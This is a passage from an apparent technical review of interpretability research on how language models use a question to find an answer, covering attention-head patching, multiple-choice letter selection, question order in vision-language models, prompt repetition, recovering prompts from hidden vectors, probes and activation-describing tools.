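When the patch in step 5 was in an early layer, the model consistently chose the equivalent of the phone, which neither question had asked for. Without the planted flag, the target's own answer still scored highest after the same patch. Planting the flag nearly swapped the scores of these two items. In question-last prompts, planting made hardly any difference, as expected, because the representations of items that come before the question can't encode whether they satisfy it.

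The experiment shows that the answer depends on information passed from the question to the items, but not what that information is. The vectors at "phone" might hold a general marker ("this matches") or a copy of the request ("an electronic device") that a later step compares with the item. To distinguish these, an investigator could average the difference between items' vectors when they match and when they don't, then add it to the vectors of an item from a category left out of the average. If the model then answered with that item, the difference would be a general marker.

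### Both routes in one prompt

Queries in question-first prompts still contain some of the condition. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved these queries into question-last prompts, causality was 0.398. This is less than half the causality of queries taken from question-last prompts, but far above the near-zero causality they found when they moved question-first queries into other question-first prompts.

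The difference between 0.398 and nearly zero must come from the target prompts, since the queries came from the same kind of prompt in both cases. In a question-last target, the items have no flags that could favour the original answer. This also fits Variengien and Winsor's success in transferring requests from question-first prompts into question-last ones. A failed query patch therefore doesn't show that the query lacks the request, because the target prompt may give the model another way to answer.

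This change in mechanism is not visible in accuracy. Four Llama and Gemma models scored between 98.4% and 99.6% on the task in both orders, so either mechanism is good enough for picking out everyday objects.

### The correct letter in a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice prompts usually put the question before the options, so the model can mark the options as it processes them. But each letter comes before the text it labels. In "(B) 1945", the token "B" can't attend to "1945", so the model can only mark this option at "1945" or a later token. To output "B", it must both find the right option and work out which letter belongs to it.

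In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 70B, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model chose the correct letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, which is about chance, but scored 32% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the options' texts. They also wrote questions that only required finding a given word among the options, and again only the largest model did better than chance.

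The researchers found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that supplied 80% of the total direct support for the correct letter. Some of these heads, which they named correct letter heads, attended from the last token to the correct letter and copied it.

To learn how these heads selected a letter, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average and a deviation from the average. Only the match between the two deviations identified the right letter, so the query must have specified which letter to read. If the heads had used a generic query such as "is this the correct letter?", the average query should have matched the right letter's key better than the others, but it did not.

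The part of the query that did this needed only three dimensions. These seemed to encode something like "the second item in the list", but the heads apparently also used something specific to the usual letters. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, patching attention computed from these three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.

The heads that supplied this information to the queries, called content gatherers, attended from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that the content gatherers' own queries held a compressed version of the question, which matched the correct option's text, but they did not test this. The attention pattern would look the same if the correct text had already been marked and a generic query found the mark.

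In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied newer open models by patching the last token's vector between two versions of the same question, one with the right answer under A and the other with it under B. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 24 or later changed the chosen letter, and a single attention head in layer 24 was responsible. Later layers mainly raised the chosen letter's score. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably, while the feed-forward steps raised the scores of all four letters.

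With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the correct answer in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 brings in the correct option's position and layer 29 brings in its label. This fits the earlier idea of a query for the nth item.

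But the two prompts in these experiments always asked the same question. The patch could carry the right option's place or label, but it couldn't show whether the model had found that option with a query about the question or with a flag.

### A general query for correct answers

The clearest evidence for a generic query comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues asked it "In what year did World War II end?" with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it correctly chose B (1945). They used QK attributions to find out why certain heads attended to option B.

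In the keys, features for "correct answer" were active at the tokens of the correct option, 1945. On the query side, much of the match came from the bias, which is the same for every prompt, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Query features that indicated a multiple-choice context strengthened this tendency. Neither the bias nor these features concern the Second World War, so the information that distinguished 1945 from the other years was in the keys.

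Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B. In two other versions, they also added these features at option A or option C. This changed the model's answer, which supports the explanation. These interventions resemble planting a flag in a list but are more precise, because they alter a particular feature and leave the rest of the option's vector alone. The attributions suggested that the "correct answer" features came from combining "1945" with features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hid the details. The published case covers a single question, so it doesn't show how often Haiku works this way.

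The generic query in Haiku is consistent with its absence in Chinchilla because the two studies examined attention to different tokens. In Chinchilla, the correct letter heads attend to the letters. Each letter comes before its option's text, so its representation can at most reflect whether an earlier option was right. The flags in Haiku were on the options' texts and the tokens just after them. A model could use a generic query to find the flagged text and then a specific query to find its letter. The content gatherers would then be reading flags rather than comparing the question with each option. To test the whole sequence, researchers could plant a flag on a wrong option's text in an open model and check whether the correct letter heads shift their attention to that option's letter.

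### When the options can't read the evidence

A flag's accuracy is limited by the information available when the model writes it. In Ok and Lee's reading tests with the passage last, the option tokens couldn't attend to the passage, so any flags on them could reflect only the model's prior knowledge or guesses.

Ok and Lee tested this in the middle and later layers by taking the options' vectors from prompts with the passage first and inserting them into prompts with the passage last. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%. Repeating the options after the passage, so that the second copy could attend to it, raised accuracy to 62.8%. Both results were below the 69.3% that the models reached with the passage first, but the gains show that the options' vectors hold useful information about which option is right.

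Two other explanations of the gap between the orders had little support. Instruction-trained models had almost the same gap as the base models they came from, and five worked examples raised accuracy with the passage last by only about three points. Both should have had more effect if the models were simply unused to seeing the passage last. The models also hadn't forgotten the options, since they could repeat them at least as well with the passage last as in the other order.

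The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two tests with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. It also depended on which option was correct, falling from 22.4 points for option A to 9.9 for option D, the closest to the passage. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. Ok and Lee attribute this to the reasoning tokens, which can read both the options and the passage. But the models scored only 58.1% with the passage first under this procedure, well below their usual 69.3%, so part of the narrowing may reflect a loss in the better order. (The two procedures also scored answers differently.)

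### Images are harder to mark than lists

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models did worse when the question came before the image, even though that order lets a model process the image with the question in mind. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of related questions only if the model gets them all right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with it last. Three other models showed the same pattern, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. Gemma 3 27B did about equally well in both orders.

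Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that models were more accurate with the image first across the datasets and model families they tested, with the largest gaps on harder reasoning tasks. Changing the order often changed the model's answer.

The question affected how Qwen3-VL represented the image. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image's vectors with those from a prompt without a question. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, where the image tokens couldn't attend to it, and 0.86 when the question came first. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, converting some of the image vectors into words gave "adult" and "chase" instead of more general terms.

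They then used attention knockout at the answer position, in all 36 layers, on 250 yes-or-no items. The table shows the change in accuracy.

| Blocked from the answer position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The answer position read the question directly when the question came last, but read the image when the question came first. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that a question placed before the image is too far away for the model to read properly when it answers. As evidence, they found that the gap between the two orders grew from 0.05 to 0.08 as the image went from 64 to 324 tokens, then levelled off.

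The knockout results also fit the marking route. When the question comes first, the image tokens have already attended to it, so the answer position could get information about the question from them without attending to the question itself. When the question comes last, its tokens can pass image information to the answer position, as in the LLaVA models, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that the image was unimportant. Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only direct attention from the answer position. Before any blocking, accuracy on these 250 items was also nearly the same in both orders (0.576 and 0.588), so the test is better evidence of which route the model uses than of why one order is worse.

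Marking may work well for lists and poorly for images because the model can classify a peach as a fruit from a single word, whereas whether an adult is chasing a child depends on several parts of the image. In Qwen3-VL's text model, each image token can attend only to earlier tokens, so there may be no single image token that reliably encodes whether the description is true. In that case, the answer position would still need the question to combine information from the different parts of the image.

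### Repeating the question

A prompt can include the question before the context, in case marking needs it there, and again near the end, where it may be easier to form a query from it. Abhinandan and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B with two benchmarks, NaturalBench and Winoground. Winoground tests whether a model can match pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order.

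| Prompt | NaturalBench | Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 0.270 | 0.223 |
| Image, question | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| Question, image, question | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Image, question, image, question | 0.374 | 0.403 |

Repeating the question added about 27 tokens, or 1% of the prompt, whereas repeating the image nearly doubled the prompt's length. The content of the second question mattered. Padding the question-first prompt with up to 120 blank tokens left the NaturalBench score at about 0.27, and putting a short cue after the image instead of the full question raised it only to 0.292.

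There is stronger evidence that repeating the question helps a question-first prompt than that it improves a question-last one. On NaturalBench, repeating the question did no better than asking it once at the end. On a test with free-form answers, repetition scored 0.821, compared with 0.811 with the question first and 0.834 with the question last. In Qwen2.5-VL, it closed only part of the gap between the two orders.

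Results for text alone are mixed, partly because researchers have repeated different things. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, 2025) repeated the entire prompt for seven commercial models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and significantly worsened none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompts to the same length with full stops didn't help.

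Repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the causal mask. The most extreme case was a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th, on which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3% to 97.3%. In the second copy of the list, the token positions of each name can attend to the question in the first copy of the prompt, so the model could mark the 25th name as it processes it. Leviathan and colleagues measured only the answers, so this marking is a guess.

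By contrast, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question, which neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. The answer position could already read the first copy of the question, and a second copy gives the passage new information only if it is placed before a passage that had no question in front of it. When the question comes last, repeating the whole prompt always puts the question before the second copy of the passage. This may explain the different results, but the studies also used different models and tests. Comparing a repeated question, a repeated passage and a fully repeated prompt on the same model would settle whether it does.

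Repetition also matters less when models reason before answering. In that setting, Leviathan and colleagues found five gains, one loss and 22 results with no significant difference. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which already puts a copy of it after the context.

### Telling the routes apart on a new task

A test for a new task should also allow for a query that holds an item's position in the list, as in the box questions. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that the last token's vector in a middle layer holds a similar address for whole facts, based on the order in which the text mentions them.

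An investigator can separate these possibilities by writing prompts in which each possibility leads to a different item. The target prompt must contain its own answer, an item that meets the source prompt's request, an item in the same position as the source's answer, and an unrelated item that can receive a planted flag. The table shows which item the model should choose if it relies on one route alone.

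| Change to the target prompt | Query holds the condition | Items hold match flags | Query holds a place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the source's query | Item that meets the source's request | Target's own answer | Item in the same place as the source's answer |
| Plant a flag on the unrelated item | Target's own answer | Unrelated item | Depends on how the model finds the place |
| Make both changes | Item that meets the source's request | Unrelated item | Item in the same place as the source's answer |

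The investigator should run the tests in all three rows with the question first and again with the question last, choosing the heads separately for each order. Planting a flag should have no effect when the question comes last. If it has an effect, the replacement has changed something about the items other than their flags, so the question-first result is unreliable too.

Real models will often give a mixture of these answers, so it's best to report how often the model picks each item and how much each item's score changes. If patching the query fails in question-first prompts, moving the same query into a question-last prompt shows whether it held the condition. If that also fails and planting a flag has no effect, the search may have taken place at another token. When the question comes last, the next place to patch is the question's tokens, since some image models search there and pass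 only the result to the answer position.

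## Measuring how much of the question is stored, and in what form

Query patching and planted flags can show which route a model uses to answer a question, but not how much of the question the answer position holds. In the Valencia prompt, the vector at "in" might encode every word of "What is the city of the story?", or only enough to distinguish a question about a city from one about a job. Four claims about such vectors are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

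| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could in principle recover the question from the vector. | Check whether different questions ever produce the same vector. | Whether any practical method, or the model itself, can read the difference |
| A simple probe can read the question from the vector. | Train a small classifier on some prompts and test it on others with new wordings and stories. | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
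| The model uses the question content in the vector. | Change that content and check whether the answer changes as predicted. | Whether the model also needs the question's own tokens |
| The vector is enough once the question tokens are hidden. | Hide those tokens from a chosen layer onward. | Whether the same is true of more complex questions |

### Different prompts almost surely give different vectors

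The claim about recovery in principle has a mathematical proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer almost surely produces a different final vector at the last token for every prompt. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random starting parameters. The proof has three steps:

1. For two prompts s and s′, define D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where θ stands for the model's parameters and r is the final vector at the last token. D is a very smooth kind of function, called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper.
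2. D isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters separates the prompts. For example, an attention head could copy the first token that differs between them to the last position. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector.
3. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. The probability therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

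The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, and it has exceptions. For example, swapping two words with identical starting vectors would change nothing. Rounding the model's numbers also breaks the assumption of exact arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of one millionth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Storing the weights with only 4 or 8 bits each didn't produce collisions either.

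We can learn little from this result about how a model handles questions, because it also applies to an untrained model with random weights. Two questions that differ by one comma also get different vectors, even if the model treats them identically. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present, but it can be in a form that no later layer responds to.

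### Recovering a prompt from the vectors at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

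SIPIT uses the vector at every position and recovers the tokens in order, so each vector has to identify only one new token. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.6 million trials. An exhaustive search that had only the last vector would face about 10¹⁰² possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work, so their algorithm doesn't show that anyone can recover a question from the answer position alone.

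The same is true of Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. For each position, they used gradient descent to adjust an artificial token vector until GPT-2 small's output at that position matched the observed one, and only then looked for the nearest real token. With 10-token prompts from web pages, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 and doubling the number of optimization steps raised the rate to 97.5%. They credit the improvement to the extra candidates, but more steps alone had already raised the rate to about 84%.

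SIPIT was at least 27 times as fast on the same kind of prompt and made no errors. The slower method has the advantage that its failures are detectable, because the recomputed vectors no longer match the observed ones after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. Most of the slower method's errors involved common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly.

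### How much could fit into one vector

If every token in a 128,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits of information, and a 20-token question would carry about 340 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 raw bits, about 190 times as many. A real question carries less than 340 bits because its words are partly predictable.

This comparison rules out a shortage of raw space, but it doesn't show how much of the question a model stores, because the raw capacity is the same whether the model stores all of it or none. Later layers also read the vector through rescaling and matrix multiplication, so they can't respond differently to every pattern of bits. The vector must also represent the current token, material from the story and the developing prediction. Even a query of 128 numbers has 2,048 raw bits, six times what the question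 needs, but a head may use just one direction in it for a category such as fruit.

Optimization can pack the content of many tokens into one or a few token positions. In 2023, Jesse Mu and colleagues introduced gist tokens, a few extra tokens placed after an instruction. During training, they blocked later tokens from attending to the instruction, so the model had to put what it needed into the gist tokens. This shortened prompts by up to 26 times. In 2025, Yuri Kuratov and colleagues optimized a single input vector until an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens from it.

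Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate optimization for each text, with the text itself as the target, so these results don't describe what ordinary models do. An ordinary model computes the vector at the answer position in a single pass, and it is trained to predict the next token while it can still attend to the question.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In one design, the part of the network that wrote the output could read only a single vector, and that vector came to encode all the letters and their positions. In the standard design, it could read one vector per letter. When the researchers replaced each of these vectors with one that encoded only its own letter and position, the network still gave the right output more than 99% of the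 time. The standard network therefore didn't need a single vector that encoded the whole list, although its vectors may have held more than this test required.

### Rebuilding text from a single vector

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a short Wikipedia passage can be reconstructed from the vector at its last token. The researchers trained a converter to turn this vector into input vectors that would make a second language model write out the passage. For 16-token passages, the reconstructions contained roughly half of the original tokens. The single-token overlap at the best layer, where 1 is a perfect score, was 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Gemma 7B.

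The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the details. Another language model scored topic preservation at 0.91 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma. In one example, a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became one about 14 films submitted to the 80th. The overlap for Llama fell from about 0.60 with 8-token passages to 0.36 with 64-token ones, while the topic score fell more slowly. When Zhao and colleagues trained the system on vectors paired with unrelated passages, it performed far worse, so the decoder wasn't just writing typical Wikipedia sentences.

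In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared how well decoders could reconstruct text from a single vector and from the vectors at all positions. They trained the decoders on 8.8 million web passages and tested them on a different kind of text. Using layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the best decoder scored 13.3 out of 100 on BLEU from the last vector alone and 95.5 from all the vectors. One reconstruction kept the country and year of a release (the United States, 2003) but changed the date from May 2 to September 23.

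BLEU requires matching phrases as well as individual tokens, so a score of 13.3 can be consistent with recovering half the tokens. Zhao and colleagues' system scored 12 to 15 BLEU on Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens, so the two studies' results agree fairly well. Both are minimum estimates, since a better decoder might recover more, and Li and colleagues stopped training their best decoder before it had converged.

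If answer positions behave like the ends of these passages, they should preserve a question's topic better than its exact wording. The topic is nearly all the model needs to answer "What is the city of the story?", but losing "before" or swapping the names in "Which city did Alice leave before she met Bob?" could change the answer. Neither study tested questions, however, and a model may preserve the details of a question more accurately than those of a passage because it has to use them to answer.

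### Reading a chosen property with a probe

A probe has an easier task than a decoder because it only has to choose among options. The usual kind computes

p = softmax(W h + b),

where h is the vector under study, p gives a probability for each possible question, and training sets W and b. An investigator could train it on answer-position vectors from prompts that ask for the city, the job or the main character. The test prompts should use new stories and new wordings, so that the probe can't succeed by recognizing particular sentences.

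The probe's accuracy gives a lower limit on how much information the vector holds about the question. If there are N equally likely questions and the probe is right with probability a, the vector holds at least

log₂ N − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(N − 1) bits,

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). A probe that identified one of 64 questions with 90% accuracy would establish at least 4.9 bits. With only three questions, even a perfect probe establishes just 1.6 bits.

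A probe can also score well by learning arbitrary associations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, kept the label fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, most of its success could come from memorizing words.

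For questions, an investigator could give each wording a random label and test the probe on the same wordings with new stories. A probe that learned these labels easily would be recognizing the wording rather than what is being asked. Another control is to train the probe on vectors from a randomly initialized model, which also differ from prompt to prompt. If the probe does better on the trained model's vectors, the difference must come from what the model learned in training.

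Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the Gemma 3 experiments, classifiers could identify a task from vectors that didn't transfer it to another prompt. To test this directly, an investigator can shift the vector from "job" toward "city", along the direction the probe uses to separate them, and check whether the answer changes from "veterinarian" to "Valencia". If the answer doesn't change, the model may still use the same information in a direction the probe didn't find. Request patching avoids this problem by replacing the whole vector.

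### What full stops hold about the preceding text

Punctuation is a natural place to look for summaries because it often comes at the end of a sentence or question. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) combined a token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Across several model families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns.

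Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from benchmark prompts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without common function words. This is weak evidence that the model relies on summaries stored at those tokens, because deleting words also makes the text less natural and can change its meaning. A better test would leave the text intact and block later tokens from attending to the punctuation.

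McCoy and colleagues studied the form of these summaries in seven language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used lists such as "lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber", simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and more complex sentences. A small trained decoder reproduced every simple sentence perfectly from the vector at the final full stop. It typically reproduced more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

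They proposed that the vector E at the full stop has the form

E ≈ W (Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

Here f_i represents a word and r_i represents its place. The product f_i ⊗ r_i is a table of every number in f_i multiplied by every number in r_i, which ties the word to its place. The matrix W turns the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size. Without the places, "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" would have the same representation.

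McCoy and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the models' vectors and giving its output to the decoder instead of the real vector. The formula worked well when it defined a word's place as its distance from both ends of the list or sentence. It worked much less well for complex sentences when it used grammatical places, such as the adjective attached to the object. The full stops therefore seem to record mainly word order.

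The formula also allows precise edits. To replace the third word of a list, the researchers subtracted the term for the old word in third place and added the term for the new one. These edits succeeded almost as often as the decoder read unedited vectors correctly. But success appears to have been judged by the trained decoder's output, so the edits show how a full stop stores a list, not whether the language model uses the stored list. McCoy and colleagues make the same point about their decoding results.

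They tested whether GPT-OSS-20b uses the stored information in arithmetic, logic, computer code and changing the grammar of sentences. When they replaced the vectors at the input's tokens in every layer with the output of a similar formula, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the version of the formula that worked best, each token's vector could record that token and all the tokens before it. They also edited the representations, and the model gave the answer expected for the edited input 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. For example, changing the representation of 3 to that of 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

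Most of this evidence concerns the material in a prompt rather than the request, because the researchers left the vectors for the task instructions unchanged. The code task comes closest to testing a question. Its prompts defined two functions and two lists, then ended with a call such as `change(y)`, and the model had to give the result of applying that function to that list. Editing the representation of the function name produced the right new answer in 95% of cases, and editing that of the list name did so in 96%.

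McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the changed token, leaving its traces at other tokens in place. This worked almost as well for replacing one word or number with another, but much less well for moving an element to a different place. In GPT-OSS, the identity of a word seems to stay mainly at its own token, while information about structure is spread over many tokens. If the same is true of questions, the vector at the answer position could encode how the parts of a question fit together, while the model still relies on the question's tokens for particular words.

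### Tools that describe a vector in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's internal vectors as input and answer questions about them. These oracles also worked on kinds of input they had not seen in training. In principle, an investigator could give an oracle the vector at the answer position and ask what the user wanted to know, without choosing the possible questions in advance.

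An oracle's failure to mention the question wouldn't show that the vector lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a vector contains from what an oracle can put into words. That study also gave its oracles one vector for every input token, so they could read a question from its own tokens. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

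Li and colleagues found a more basic problem with such tools, which is that their descriptions can come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the vectors. On questions about facts, such as a country's currency, one tool that described Llama's vectors was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a Llama model that saw only the original text. The researchers then trained target models on the attributes of invented people. Describing models that knew nothing about these people had zero accuracy when reading the target models' vectors. When a describing model knew about the invented people and the target model didn't, the describing model still reported their attributes from the target's vectors.

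A tool that only restates the input is of little use for most purposes, but here the aim is to recover part of the input. The describing model's own knowledge is still a problem, because if a late vector already contains "Valencia", the tool could guess that the question asked for a city. A good control would use a character who was born in Rome and still lives there, with one prompt asking where the character was born and another asking where the character lives. A tool that reads the question from the vector should distinguish these prompts even though the answer is the same.

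Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to check the description. One model describes a single vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

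The descriptions often contained false statements about the prompt, and this didn't improve with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The method might therefore reveal that a vector concerns someone's job but get the person's name wrong.

Editing a description can also test whether the model uses what the description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet that it would normally have ended with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The same procedure could replace "asks for the main character" with "asks for the city" in a description of the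 answer position.

The closest attempt to recover a prompt from the position that produces an answer comes from security research. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that tries to rebuild a user's prompt from the single vector that generates a token in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers trained it on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and vectors, excluding the wordings used in the attack. Because the decoder tries to rebuild the whole prompt, even a good reconstruction wouldn't separate the request from its context. No published work seems to show that any of these tools can recover a question from the answer position while the story and the answer are controlled.

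### Hiding the question from a chosen layer onward

None of these methods shows whether the answer position can do without the question's tokens. Even request patching leaves this open, because the later layers can still read the question in the target prompt. That question asks for something else, but it may share useful words with the patched request, such as "of the story". A stricter test would hide the question after a chosen layer L:

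1. Put the story first, then the question, then a neutral opening such as "The answer is". In this order, the story's tokens can't carry match flags.
2. Run the model normally through layer L.
3. In all later layers, block the answer position from attending to the question and to every token after it except itself. Leave the story and the first token of the prompt readable.
4. In the same layers, replace the story's keys and values with those of a second story of the same length, saved from a separate run.
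5. Record the answer, then repeat for each L.

Step 4 matters because the answer position might already hold "Valencia" by layer L, and the model could then answer correctly without any record of the question. If the model outputs the city in the second story, the vector must have kept enough of the request to guide a new search. As a control, the investigator should hide an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which should make little difference. Hiding the question from the first layer should make the model guess.

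"All for One" found that Llama-3-8B could finish short sums after losing access to the numbers' tokens halfway through, which is a partial precedent for the story test. The story test would be harder because the model would still have to find something in the text.

This test could also measure how much of the request the model can use. Suppose each story gives eight attributes for each of eight people, with a different answer to each of the 64 possible questions. If the model answered 90% correctly with the question hidden, the formula for probes would imply that at least 4.9 bits of the request had reached the answer in usable form. If the model often gave the right attribute for the wrong person, the vector at layer L would have preserved "job" better than "Alice". Repeating the test with more people, more attributes or an added condition would show when one vector can no longer carry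 the whole request.
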